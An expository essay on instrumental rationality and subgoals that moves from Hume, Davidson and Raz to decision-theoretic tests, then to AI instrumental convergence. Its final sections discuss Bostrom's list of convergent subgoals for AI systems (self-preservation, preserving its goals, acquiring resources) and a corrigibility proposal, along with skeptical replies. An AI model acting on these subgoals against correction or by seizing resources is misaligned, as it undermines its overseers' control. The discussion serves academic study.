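# When Beliefs and Desires Make a Subgoal Rational, and Whether Capable Agents Would Share the Same Subgoals

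## How beliefs and desires give an agent a reason to take a means

A person reasons instrumentally when they want an end, work out what means would help bring it about, and take those means because they would help. Nearly all accounts of practical rationality include instrumental reasoning, but philosophers disagree about how large a part of rationality it is and about what exactly has gone wrong when someone does it badly.

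Suppose Ines wants to stay dry on her walk to work. She believes that it may well rain and that an umbrella would help, so she goes to find hers. If she wants to stay dry for its own sake, staying dry is a *final goal* (or "final desire"). Having the umbrella with her is a *subgoal*, a state she aims at because she expects it to help her reach a final goal. She also has an *instrumental reason* to take the umbrella, which is a reason to do something because it serves a goal she has. If she wants to stay dry only to be comfortable, then comfort is the final goal and staying dry is also a subgoal.

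Her reason to take the umbrella depends on both what she believes and what she wants. She would have no reason to take it if she enjoyed the rain, or if she wanted to stay dry but thought the umbrella was full of holes. So to predict an agent's subgoals, we need to know what it believes and wants, or else have an argument that agents with many different wants would have the same subgoals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals do serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

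The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts anything that may help to bring about an end as a means. In this literature, a means need not be a tool or be certain to work. It may cause the end, as flicking a switch causes the light to go on. It may be part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, or a precondition of it, as registering for a conference is for attending it. It may also prevent an obstacle, as vaccination prevents an illness that might have kept a child from finishing the school year.

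### Belief and desire as a pair

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that belief alone does not move anyone to act. In his *Dissertation on the Passions*, he defined reason as the judgment of truth and falsehood, and wrote that it "can never, of itself, be any motive to the will". Knowing a fact gives a person no motive to act unless the fact excites desire or aversion. In the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. On this view, passions cannot be mistaken about the world because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent it.

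Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their desires, though it is doubtful that Hume held it. Suppose a driver intends to go to Memphis and stays on the wrong highway because he believes it goes there. Hume would find fault with the driver's belief but not with his intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters conclude that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason altogether. *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* likewise argues that he does not belong in the modern dispute that often invokes his name. The Humean claim about what motivates people does not depend on the claim about what they have reason to do.

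The belief-desire account in its modern form comes from a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. Donald Davidson asked how a reason explains an action when it is the agent's own reason for acting. He answered that the agent has a primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Ines, for example, favours acts that keep her dry and believes that taking the umbrella is such an act. The attitude can be a passing urge, a moral view, an aesthetic principle or a social convention, among other things, and the agent need not think the act is worth doing. Davidson gave the example of a man who may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing it would be worth it.

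A belief and a desire together explain an action only under some descriptions. Davidson flips a switch, turns on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. These are all descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on explains why he turned on the light, but not why he alerted the prowler. So an agent's subgoals are far fewer than the effects of its behaviour.

An agent can have a reason to do something, and do it, without acting for that reason. Suppose Ines wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella would help, but picks it up only because she has promised to return it to a friend. Davidson distinguished this from acting for a reason by holding that the primary reason for an action is its cause. The two cases can look the same to an observer, which makes it hard to establish that an agent took a means *as* a means.

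On Davidson's account, desire also passes from the end to the means. Someone who pulls weeds to have a beautiful lawn also wants to pull the weeds; otherwise, wanting the lawn could not explain the weeding. But the derived desire should still serve the original end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Ryan Millsap. Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is a means to the display, and baking a giant loaf is one way of baking a loaf. Each of these steps is sound, but a giant loaf would leave no flour for the cake and so defeat the purpose of baking a loaf.

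### Gin and petrol

Ines could be wrong about the weather. Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, discusses how a mistaken belief affects a person's reasons. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol. But if the man does drink it, the explanation has exactly the same form as it would if the bottle had held gin: he wanted a gin and tonic and thought this was the way to get one. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, although he thinks he has, and that if he drinks it he acts rationally relative to his false belief. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, if a fact he is unaware of bears closely enough on something he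 wants.

We can therefore ask separately whether taking a means would fit with the agent's other attitudes and whether the agent in fact has reason to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a related distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, and motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. The petrol drinker acts for a motivating reason and, if Williams is right, has no normative one. One intermediate position is that his normative reasons depend on the evidence available to him, so that a convincing label on the bottle would affect whether he has reason to drink.

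Williams held that desires based on false beliefs don't give an agent reasons, but he still tied reasons to what the agent cares about. His other well-known case is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from his actual concerns would lead him to join. Williams thought it very plausible that all claims like the family's, which say an agent has a reason whatever his motivations, are false. But he counted loyalties and long-term projects as motivations, as well as appetites, and he thought deliberation could add or remove motivations.

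### Means-end coherence

People can also fail to act rationally when all their relevant beliefs are true. In one of John Broome's examples, a man intends to live and knows that his hotel is on fire and that the only escape is through the open window. He sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He is plainly irrational, but Hume's account can't explain this by a false belief, because he has none that is relevant.

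The man has broken the requirement of *means-end coherence*, which forbids intending an end and believing a means necessary for it while not intending the means. The requirement concerns intending rather than wanting, because someone can coherently want an expensive car and decline the kind of job that would pay for it. It also applies only if the agent believes the means is necessary. Ines is coherent if she leaves the umbrella at home and wears a raincoat, and Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, likewise allows an agent to pass over one sufficient means for another that is equally good. More precisely, the agent must believe that *intending* the means, and intending it now, is necessary. A dentist may be sure that pulling the tooth will hurt without having to intend the pain, and a new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork.

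Given all these conditions, clear violations may be quite rare. This makes coherence somewhat less useful for predicting subgoals, because it requires a subgoal only when the agent sees a single way to reach its end, and most ends can be reached in several ways.

Even then, philosophers dispute how to interpret the requirement. On the *narrow-scope* reading, an agent that intends the end and believes the means necessary can comply only by intending the means. On the *wide-scope* reading, the requirement governs the combination of attitudes, so the agent can comply by intending the means, dropping the end, or revising the belief that the means is necessary, although revising the belief is hardly honest if it is well supported.

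The case that has led people to the wide-scope reading is a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If rationality requires him to intend the killing, and people ought to do what rationality requires, then his ambition makes it the case that he ought to intend murder. The wide-scope reading avoids this conclusion because he can satisfy the requirement by giving up the ambition instead.

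Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argued that the wide-scope reading still gives the ruler some reason to take the means, which is the conclusion it was supposed to avoid. If he has a reason to *either drop the end or take the means*, then taking the means is one way of doing what he has reason to do. Broome replied with a counterexample. Suppose a person has reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. She could eat the lunch in front of her, or she could kill herself. Plainly, Broome said, it does not follow that she has any reason to kill herself. In a rejoinder, *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) was prepared to say that perhaps she does have such a reason, but one so much weaker than the reasons against that it sounds absurd to mention it. That may explain why the claim sounds wrong, but it also commits Raz to a very large number of reasons that nobody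 would ever act on, and readers who cannot believe in them will side with Broome.

A different worry about treating taking the means and giving up the goal alike is that people who see that their goal requires some step mostly take the step rather than give up the goal. In *Instrumental Mythology*, a reply to Raz, Schroeder (2005) held that a theory should reflect some asymmetry of this kind. Raz attributed the asymmetry to timing. People seldom settle on a goal before thinking about what it will require, so by the time a means comes up, they already regard the goal as worth some trouble.

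The dispute matters less for an agent that cannot or will not give up its end. If its belief that the means is necessary is also firm, it can satisfy the requirement on either reading only by taking the means. The wide-scope reading is a useful warning about agents that hold their ends loosely. Such an agent may give up its goal when it learns that a necessary means has serious drawbacks, and so never acquire the subgoal.

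### What is wanted and what is worth wanting

So far the ends have come from what agents want. The main rival view bases reasons on what is valuable. Suppose a madman's strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and he knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for doing so. Intending to press it fits with everything he believes and wants. According to a *desire-based* theory, he ought to intend to press it. According to a *value-based* theory, the ends he has reason to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of his wants, so presumably it is not the case that he ought to intend to press it.

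Raz worked out a view of the second kind. His central idea, the facilitative principle, is that when someone has an undefeated reason to do something, she has reason to follow any one (but only one) of the plans open to her that would make it possible. This holds whether or not she has adopted it as an end. If Annabel has a two-year-old in her care but cares only about her career, she still has reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to deny that she has reason to buy the food. Adopting an end also does not create a reason where there was none. A would-be murderer does not acquire a reason to poison his victim by making the death his goal. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, disagreed with Raz about much else but was sure he was right about this. Schroeder disagreed, and defended the view that having an end does give a person reason to take the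 necessary means.

An obvious difficulty for Raz is that an incompetent murderer seems irrational in just the way that an incompetent philanthropist does. If the murderer had no reason to buy the poison, it is unclear what mistake he made in forgetting it. Raz gave the example of a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer to buy it, but has no intention of ever making one. He located the fault in how she functions, whatever the merits of the car. She shows an executive defect, like dithering or changing one's mind every other day, and all of these are failures of one general capacity to respond to reasons as one sees them. The myth in his title is that there is a separate "instrumental" rationality with its own principles. He also thought that some people are rational even though the usual principle implies that they are not. For example, a smoker who believes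 that stopping at once is the only way to quit, and who is still working up the nerve to do it, is not yet irrational.

Later writers have mostly stopped treating means and ends as a special problem. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections are instances of a broader worry about whether there is any reason to be coherent. That question remains open, and the two camps still disagree about the madman. Desire-based theorists have to accept that he ought to carry out his plan. Value-based theorists still need to answer Williams's complaint by explaining how something can be a reason for an agent who would never be moved by it.

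If the madman's goals and beliefs are fixed, the two sides can still agree about what he is likely to do. Raz wrote that his intention to go north is no more a reason for him to go there than a tree's leaning north is, but that the intention, unlike the tree, is likely to make him go. A value-based theorist can also explain why people pursue bad ends. On Raz's view, people generally believe their ends are worth having, and so believe they have reason to take steps towards them. The two sides may disagree about whether the madman's goals will last. Someone who thinks a clear-headed agent can see what is valuable might expect him to abandon his war on reflection. On Williams's view, reflection could lead him to do that only by starting from something else he already cares about.

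### Strengths of belief and desire

Means-end coherence treats belief and intention as all or nothing, which is too coarse for most choices. Suppose a journal asks Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, to review a book. He can't write the review unless he accepts, but even if he accepts he is very unlikely to write it. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that she would very probably write the review if she accepted. Accepting is a necessary means for both, but Dispatch seems to have much more reason to accept.

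Decision theory, a field in which Davidson worked before he wrote about reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, handles such cases with numbers. Probabilities stand for strengths of belief, and values (or utilities) for strengths of desire. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

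EU(act) = P(outcome 1 given the act) × value of outcome 1 + P(outcome 2 given the act) × value of outcome 2 + …

According to the standard theory, an agent should choose an act with at least as much expected utility as any other act open to it.

Let Ines value arriving dry at 10 and arriving wet at 0, and let the nuisance of carrying an umbrella cost her 1 either way. She thinks that without the umbrella she has a 60% chance of staying dry. With it the chance is 95%, since a gust might turn it inside out. Then:

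- taking the umbrella: 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−1) = 8.5
- leaving it at home: 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 0 = 6

She should take the umbrella. It raises her chance of staying dry by 35 percentage points, and staying dry is worth 10 to her, so the gain is 0.35 × 10, or 3.5. Subtracting the nuisance of 1 leaves a difference of 2.5. A change in either her beliefs or her desires can reverse the result. If the forecast improves, so that her chances of staying dry are 95% without the umbrella and 99% with it, the gain is only 0.4, which is less than the nuisance, and she should leave the umbrella behind. She should also leave it behind if the forecast stays the same but she values staying dry at only 2, because the gain is then 0.7. In both cases she still wants to stay dry and still believes that the umbrella would help.

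The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every value or adding the same amount to each would not change the ranking of the acts. Whose probabilities are used matters much more. Drinking from the bottle ranks highest on the gin drinker's own probabilities, which are the ones to use in predicting what he will do. Someone who knows about the petrol and wants to advise him has to use different ones.

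## When a subgoal beats the other means available

When the forecast improved, Ines still had a reason to take her umbrella, but it did not outweigh the nuisance. So an agent can have *some* reason to seek a subgoal without having a *weighty* one. Even when the reason is weighty, seeking the subgoal may still not be the *best* thing the agent could do. A slight reason can be enough if the subgoal has almost no downside and the agent has nothing better to do.

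Elson (2019), in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, describes a raffle with 500 tickets and a new bike as the prize. Rhys wants the bike and is first in line to buy tickets. If he buys n tickets, his chance of winning is n/500. Wanting the bike gives him a reason to buy 50 tickets, a stronger reason to buy 257, and the strongest reason to buy all 500. But he presumably has other uses for his money, so this doesn't settle how many he should buy.

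Buying tickets *promotes* Rhys's goal. Almost everyone who writes about instrumental reasons agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it would promote one of the agent's goals, but they disagree about what promotion is.

### More likely than what?

The obvious proposal is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely. But more likely than what? The proposal needs a *baseline*:

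An act promotes a goal if and only if P(goal given the act) > baseline.

Philosophers have found it hard to say what the baseline is. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, uses the career of an academic called Artie to show what is wrong with three proposed baselines.

Mark Schroeder suggested judging whether an act promotes a goal by comparing it with doing nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it by doing nothing, but any further step, even a polite follow-up, would lead to a rejection. Doing nothing obviously promotes Artie's goal. But the baseline is the chance of getting the job if Artie does nothing, and doing nothing can't raise the chance above that, so by this test it doesn't promote the goal. Elson calls this the problem of the "sticky baseline". If promoting a goal means exceeding some baseline, an agent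 can never have a reason merely to stay at it.

Stephen Finlay suggested comparing doing the act with not doing it. Suppose that Artie will get the job by emailing either the head of department or the dean, but not by emailing the president of the college. Suppose also that Artie would email the dean if not the head of department. Then Artie is certain to get the job with or without the email to the head of department, so on Finlay's baseline that email does not promote getting the job, even though sending it guarantees the job. This is a bad result for anyone interested in capable agents, because they will often have a good second plan, which on this baseline would leave them with no reason to carry out the first.

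We could instead compare the chance of the goal after the act with the chance just before it. Artie, now employed, wants tenure and may publish regularly, sporadically or never. Artie is conscientious, so the probabilities of adopting these plans are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. The chances of tenure given each plan are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001. Before Artie chooses, the chance of tenure is therefore:

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

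If Artie publishes sporadically, the chance falls to 0.75. On this baseline, publishing sporadically works against getting tenure, even though it is far better than not publishing. The prior chance is so high only because Artie was likely to publish regularly. If we swap the probabilities of publishing regularly and never publishing, so that Artie will probably publish nothing, the prior chance of tenure drops to about 0.095, and publishing sporadically greatly promotes tenure.

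It is hard to see why Artie's reasons should depend on how likely Artie is to act on them. Elson presses the point with an agent who is certain to push the one button that will satisfy her desire. Before she moves, it is already certain that her desire will be satisfied. Pushing the button doesn't make that more probable, so on this baseline she has no reason to push. But then we can't say she was certain to push because she had a reason to. Eden Lin, who defends the baseline, doubts that such cases exist.

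Elson also points out that Lin's view can still rank the options correctly. If publishing sporadically lowers Artie's chance of tenure slightly and never publishing lowers it a lot, he has more reason against never publishing than against publishing sporadically. Any single baseline gives the same ranking, because subtracting the same number from every option's probability leaves their order unchanged. The choice of baseline affects whether Artie has a reason to publish sporadically and how strong that reason is, but not which plan is best for getting tenure.

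### Comparing the options with each other

Sharadin and Finnur Dellsén proposed dropping the search for a single baseline. On their view, an act promotes a goal only in comparison with another act, and does so if the goal is more likely given the first act than given the second. Emailing the head of department rather than the president promotes getting the job, but emailing the head rather than the dean does not. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure if the alternative is never publishing, but not if it is publishing regularly. For Artie, doing nothing rather than following up promotes getting the Princeton job.

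Instrumental reasons are then *contrastive* too, meaning that each is a reason to do one thing rather than a particular alternative. People usually leave the alternative out because the context makes it obvious. A friend can tell Artie that emailing the dean would help if the only other idea is to email the president. The same remark would be misleading if Artie had asked whether to email the head of department instead. Sharadin uses this to argue against instrumental convergence, since a reason to acquire vast resources rather than none need not be a reason to acquire them rather than moderate resources.

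Elson keeps a single baseline but sets it as low as is reasonable. On his minimal account, an act promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than at least one of the agent's other options would. Of Artie's three plans, only never publishing fails to promote tenure. Elson accepts that this "makes promotion easy and reasons cheap". That seems tolerable, provided we remember that saying an agent has some reason to seek a subgoal tells us little about the agent.

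We also need to know how much reason it has. Matthew Bedke takes this up in "Ends to Means", a paper in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* (2017). He measures every act against the worst one available, meaning the one that would make the end least likely:

weight of the reason for the act = weight of the end × [P(end given the act) − P(end given the worst available act)]

If tenure has a weight of 1, Artie's reason to publish regularly has a weight of 0.949 and his reason to publish sporadically has a weight of 0.749. So he has a weighty reason to publish sporadically, although that is not the best plan.

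Bedke arrived at this formula by eliminating others. Suppose he wants to finish a paper, and his chance of finishing is 0.75 if he stays at home, 0.5 if he goes to the park and 0.25 if he goes to the cinema. If we compared each act with the average of the others, going to the park would not be a means to finishing, because the average of 0.75 and 0.25 is also 0.5. But if his chance at home fell to 0.74, going to the park would become a means, although nothing about the park had changed. Comparing each act with zero avoids this problem, but then even his worst option counts as a means if it leaves him any chance of finishing.

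Finlay's baseline does worse because it varies from one act to another, so it can rank one of two equally good means above the other. Suppose Bedke could also work in a coffee shop, where his chance of finishing is 0.75, the same as at home. He will go to the coffee shop. If he didn't, he would go to the cinema, so going to the coffee shop raises his chance by 0.5. If he didn't stay at home, he would go to the coffee shop, so staying at home doesn't raise his chance at all.

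Bedke's own formula also has an odd consequence. If he could also spend the day in a casino, with a 0.05 chance of finishing the paper, his reason to go to the park would grow from 0.25 to 0.45 of the weight of the end. He says he is "conflicted" about letting weights depend on which options are available, and he ranks the zero baseline a close second. This matters less than it might seem for someone making a choice, because staying at home still beats going to the park by 0.25, however bad the worst option is.

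### Whether the means does the work

Bedke uses a case about missile defence to argue that the weight of a reason should not depend on how likely the means is to play a part in bringing about the end. A rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and the defenders have already fired one interceptor, which has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. They can now either fire a second interceptor or use an electromagnetic pulse, but not both. A second interceptor would raise the chance of stopping the warhead to 0.75, but it can help only if the first one misses, so its chance of being what stops the warhead is 0.25. The pulse has a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor arrives. If the pulse fails, the first interceptor still has its 0.5 chance, so the total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The pulse is more likely to be what stops the warhead, but the defenders should fire the second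 interceptor, because they want the warhead stopped and that option makes this most likely.

A means must still *make* the end more likely. In an example from Niko Kolodny, a boxer gives himself away with a small movement every time he is about to throw a punch. He is more likely to land a punch when he makes the movement than when he doesn't, but the movement doesn't help him land it. Similarly, we might find that successful firms tend to have expensive offices, but that wouldn't mean a struggling firm should rent one.

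People sometimes reach an end by doing something that made it less likely. Ann slices her golf ball, which normally ruins a shot, and gets a hole in one. Bedke replies that slicing the ball exactly that way may well have raised her chance of a hole in one, but that she lacks the control to do it on purpose, so it was not a means she could have chosen. That seems right for our purposes, because an agent deciding which subgoal to pursue can't choose an action it could perform only by luck.

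### Getting closer to a goal

All these accounts assume that a goal's probability can change. Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, argued that people can also promote goals they have no chance of achieving. Suppose a woman wants to live forever, which is impossible, and someone offers her a pill that would add a thousand years to her life. Sharadin thought she has a reason to take it, because the world would then *fit* her desire better. Similarly, if Julie has three bars of chocolate and wants six, getting a fourth brings the world closer to what she wants.

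DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, offered a simpler explanation. Someone who wants to live forever probably also wants to live for another thousand years, and the pill plainly promotes that second desire. If living forever is the only relevant thing she wants, it is no longer obvious that she has a reason to take the pill. They made the same reply about a person who wants to have no desires and could take up Buddhist training to reduce their number. If she would rather have many desires than a few in the event that she doesn't get rid of them all, the training gives her less of what she wants.

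A more serious limitation is that fit alone leaves out most subgoals. If Julie drives to the shop, she still has three bars of chocolate when she arrives. The drive makes it more likely that she will have six, but it doesn't make the world any more like one in which she does. On Sharadin's 2014 account, an act can therefore promote a goal either by improving the fit or by raising the probability. Sharadin and Dellsén later combined the two ideas into *expected* fit.

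Expected utility already accounts for partial success, because it assigns a value to each possible outcome. Four bars may be worth two-thirds as much to Julie as six, or nothing if she needs exactly six for a recipe. Their value depends on how much she wants four bars, which we can't work out from how close four is to six.

### A test for pursuing a subgoal

To find out whether a subgoal is the agent's best option, we need to compare it with everything else the agent could do. Let:

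- q be the chance of securing the subgoal if the agent tries
- v1 be the value of going on from there if it succeeds
- v0 be the value of going on if it fails
- c be the cost of trying, whether or not it succeeds
- d be the expected value of the best alternative

Then, by the standard theory, the agent should seek the subgoal only if:

q·v1 + (1 − q)·v0 − c > d

If the two sides are equal, the agent may do either. The values v1 and v0 depend on what the agent will actually do next. Professor Procrastinate could easily achieve the subgoal of accepting the book review, but his v1 is low because he would not then write it.

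Consider a courier who has a parcel to deliver on an electric scooter with a half-empty battery. He values delivering the parcel at 1 and failing to deliver it at 0, so the value of each way of going on is just his chance of delivering. If he leaves now, that chance is 0.70. He could recharge first. He thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the charger works, in which case he would have a 0.95 chance of delivering the parcel. If it is broken, his chance would be only 0.60, because the detour would have used up some of his battery. The delay would cost him 0.10 either way. So recharging is worth:

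0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.815

This is more than 0.70, so he should recharge.

Now suppose a colleague offers to lend him a van, which would give him a 0.85 chance of delivering the parcel with no delay. Nothing about the scooter or the charger has changed, but recharging is no longer his best option.

| Option | Chance of delivery | Cost of delay | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
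| Recharge first | 0.915 | 0.10 | 0.815 |
| Borrow the van | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

Recharging still promotes delivery compared with leaving now, and it gives the parcel its best chance of arriving. By Bedke's measure, the courier's goal of delivering the parcel gives him a reason of weight 0.215 to recharge and one of only 0.15 to borrow the van. But he also cares about the delay, which makes borrowing the van the better choice overall.

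We can rearrange the test to find out how confident the courier has to be in the charger. As long as success is worth more than failure, the subgoal wins only if:

q > (d + c − v0) / (v1 − v0)

Recharging beats leaving now only if q is more than about 0.57. It can't beat the van, because even a charger that was certain to work (q = 1) would only make recharging as good as the van.

A stronger desire to deliver the parcel could make recharging the best option again. If delivery were worth 3 to him and the delay still counted 0.10 against recharging, recharging would be worth 3 × 0.915 − 0.10 = 2.645 and borrowing the van 2.55. Recharging is the better option whenever delivery is worth more than about 1.54. So an agent that cares about little besides its goal will accept more burdensome preparation than an agent with the same beliefs and a wider range of concerns.

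When we assign these numbers, we should avoid counting the same value twice. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that an event's instrumental value depends on what the event is expected to lead to, so adding up all the instrumental values in a chain of events gives a meaningless total. The courier shouldn't add something to v1 for having a full battery if the battery matters only because it helps him deliver the parcel. But if a full battery would also help with tomorrow's parcels, that further benefit belongs in v1.

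Anyone who predicts that many different agents will pursue the same subgoal has to show that it passes this test for each of them. The subgoal's benefits to each agent must outweigh its drawbacks, and the net benefit must be greater than the agent would get from doing anything else. The best alternative may differ from one agent to the next.

### The limits a subgoal takes over from its plan

So far we have considered only whether the agent secures a subgoal, but how it does so also matters. If the courier threw the parcel away to reach the charger quickly, his battery would be full but v1 would be zero. Kenny made the same kind of mistake when he used up the flour for the cake on a giant loaf.

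In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) think that this makes subgoals a different kind of thing from final goals. They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, he doesn't care if the oven melts or the leftover eggs break. But while he is out buying cocoa powder, he cares about the oven and the eggs because he still needs them. So his subgoal, unlike his final goal, comes with unstated limits on how he may pursue it.

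The limits are broader in their second example, a chef whose only final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so while baking a cake today, he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that a wide range of dishes might need. His colleagues are working on other dishes, so if he uses some of the eggs, he puts the rest back where they will look for them. He also tries to keep clean plates and counter space available, because everyone in the kitchen needs them.

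Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles *corrigibility*, which is roughly an AI system's disposition to let people correct it without interfering. They suggest building an AI system with no final goals. It would treat even its highest goals as the chef treats the cake, and would avoid interfering with the subgoals that many kinds of agents share. Since most agents rely on those subgoals, Wentworth and Lorell hope the system would stay out of almost everyone's way.

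One reader of the post objected that the chefs are considerate because they all work for the same restaurant. Two agents who know they share an end will want to keep each other informed, whether or not either is pursuing a subgoal. The same reader predicted that an agent with only the widely shared subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason why it would respect agents with different final goals. A defender of the proposal replied that the agent would build these things only in ways that left other agents' plans intact and made the results easy for them to use. Another suggestion was that a planner could put internal prices on everything its subgoals used up or damaged, so that respecting the limits would be like respecting property rights.

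The objection seems right about where the limits come from. A rival restaurant across the street also needs clean plates, but the chef's final goal gives him no reason to leave it any. Wentworth and Lorell themselves allow that he might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Designers who wanted an agent to respect the rival's need for plates would have to build in that respect or give the agent some other reason to care. The limits also don't depend on the goal being instrumental. If the baker wanted his cake for its own sake but also wanted to make bread tomorrow, he would still look after the oven, because he protects whatever else he has a use for.

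All of this assumes that an agent keeps a subgoal only as long as it is a good way to reach the goal it serves. *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused* questions whether human goals work like that, using an analogy with genes. Some genes evolved early, and later ones were selected for compatibility with them, so the early genes became hard to replace without breaking what depended on them. Similarly, people develop strategies for getting what they first valued, and those strategies become fixed and give rise to further strategies. If recharging had become that kind of habit for the courier, he might keep doing it even with the van waiting outside.

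## Predicting an agent's subgoals without knowing its goals

We knew that the courier wanted to deliver the parcel and how much he minded a delay, so we could work out that he should borrow the van. We may not know what an unfamiliar agent wants or how much it minds different outcomes. We could still predict some of its subgoals if some means were useful for almost any goal.

Philosophers used this idea long before anyone applied it to machines. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant considered a man who is doing well and sees no reason to help others. Kant argued that the man cannot consistently will that nobody ever help anybody, because he will sometimes need help himself. The argument does not depend on the man's particular ends, since anyone with ends and limited powers may need help with them. Kant also thought that a rational being wants to develop its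 abilities because they are useful for all sorts of purposes.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls needed a way to compare how well off people are when they want different things. He used *primary goods*, which a rational person wants whatever else they want. These include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own aims, and he thought they would still know enough to want more of these goods. He had humans living together in mind, so his list may not apply to an agent that has no use for income, for example.

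The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the idea to artificial intelligence in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to improve and protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom (2012) agreed with the underlying idea in *The Superintelligent Will* but found the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge that the agent might struggle to resist. He noted that most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

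### Any goal, but the same subgoals

Bostrom's paper defends two theses. One, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. A superintelligent system, one that reasons far better than any human, might have only one final goal, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

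Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act, but Bostrom does not rely on that view. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at means-end reasoning and still lack whatever else it takes to understand them.

If intelligence tells us so little about an agent's goals, how can we predict what it will do? Bostrom suggests three ways. We may know what its designers wanted and trust them to have succeeded. We may know that it started as a copy of a human mind and probably kept some human motives. Failing both, we can look for subgoals that would serve a wide range of final goals. He lists five, which many intelligent agents are likely to share if his *instrumental convergence thesis* is right:

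- **Self-preservation.** An agent that is still around can go on working towards its goal.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
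- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom attaches conditions to all five. Technology, for example, takes effort to obtain, learn and fit in with what an agent already uses, and it can harm some of the people it affects. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons, because the looms threatened to make their skills worthless. So Bostrom counts technology as a shared subgoal only if we assess its costs and benefits in a particular setting and by the agent's own final goals.

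### Useful to have and worth pursuing

The instrumental convergence thesis contains an inference from the *usefulness claim*, that having certain things would help with most final goals, to the *pursuit claim*, that most agents would seek those things. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this is not a good inference, and Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* for much the same reason.

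Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is very unlikely to try to become one. He values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he would probably fail. In our test for pursuing a subgoal, v1 (the value of going on from success) may be high, but q (the chance of success) is tiny and c (the cost of trying) is large. He also has other things to do with his life, so d (the value of the best alternative) is high too. The usefulness claim, that success would be better than failure, is therefore not enough to establish the pursuit claim, which also depends on all the other quantities.

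Thorstad emphasises that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He also argues that predictions of catastrophe need a claim about how far agents would go to pursue a subgoal, which is even stronger than the pursuit claim.

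We could make the usefulness claim true by definition, for example by defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Gallow replies that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent agents will use birthday candles.

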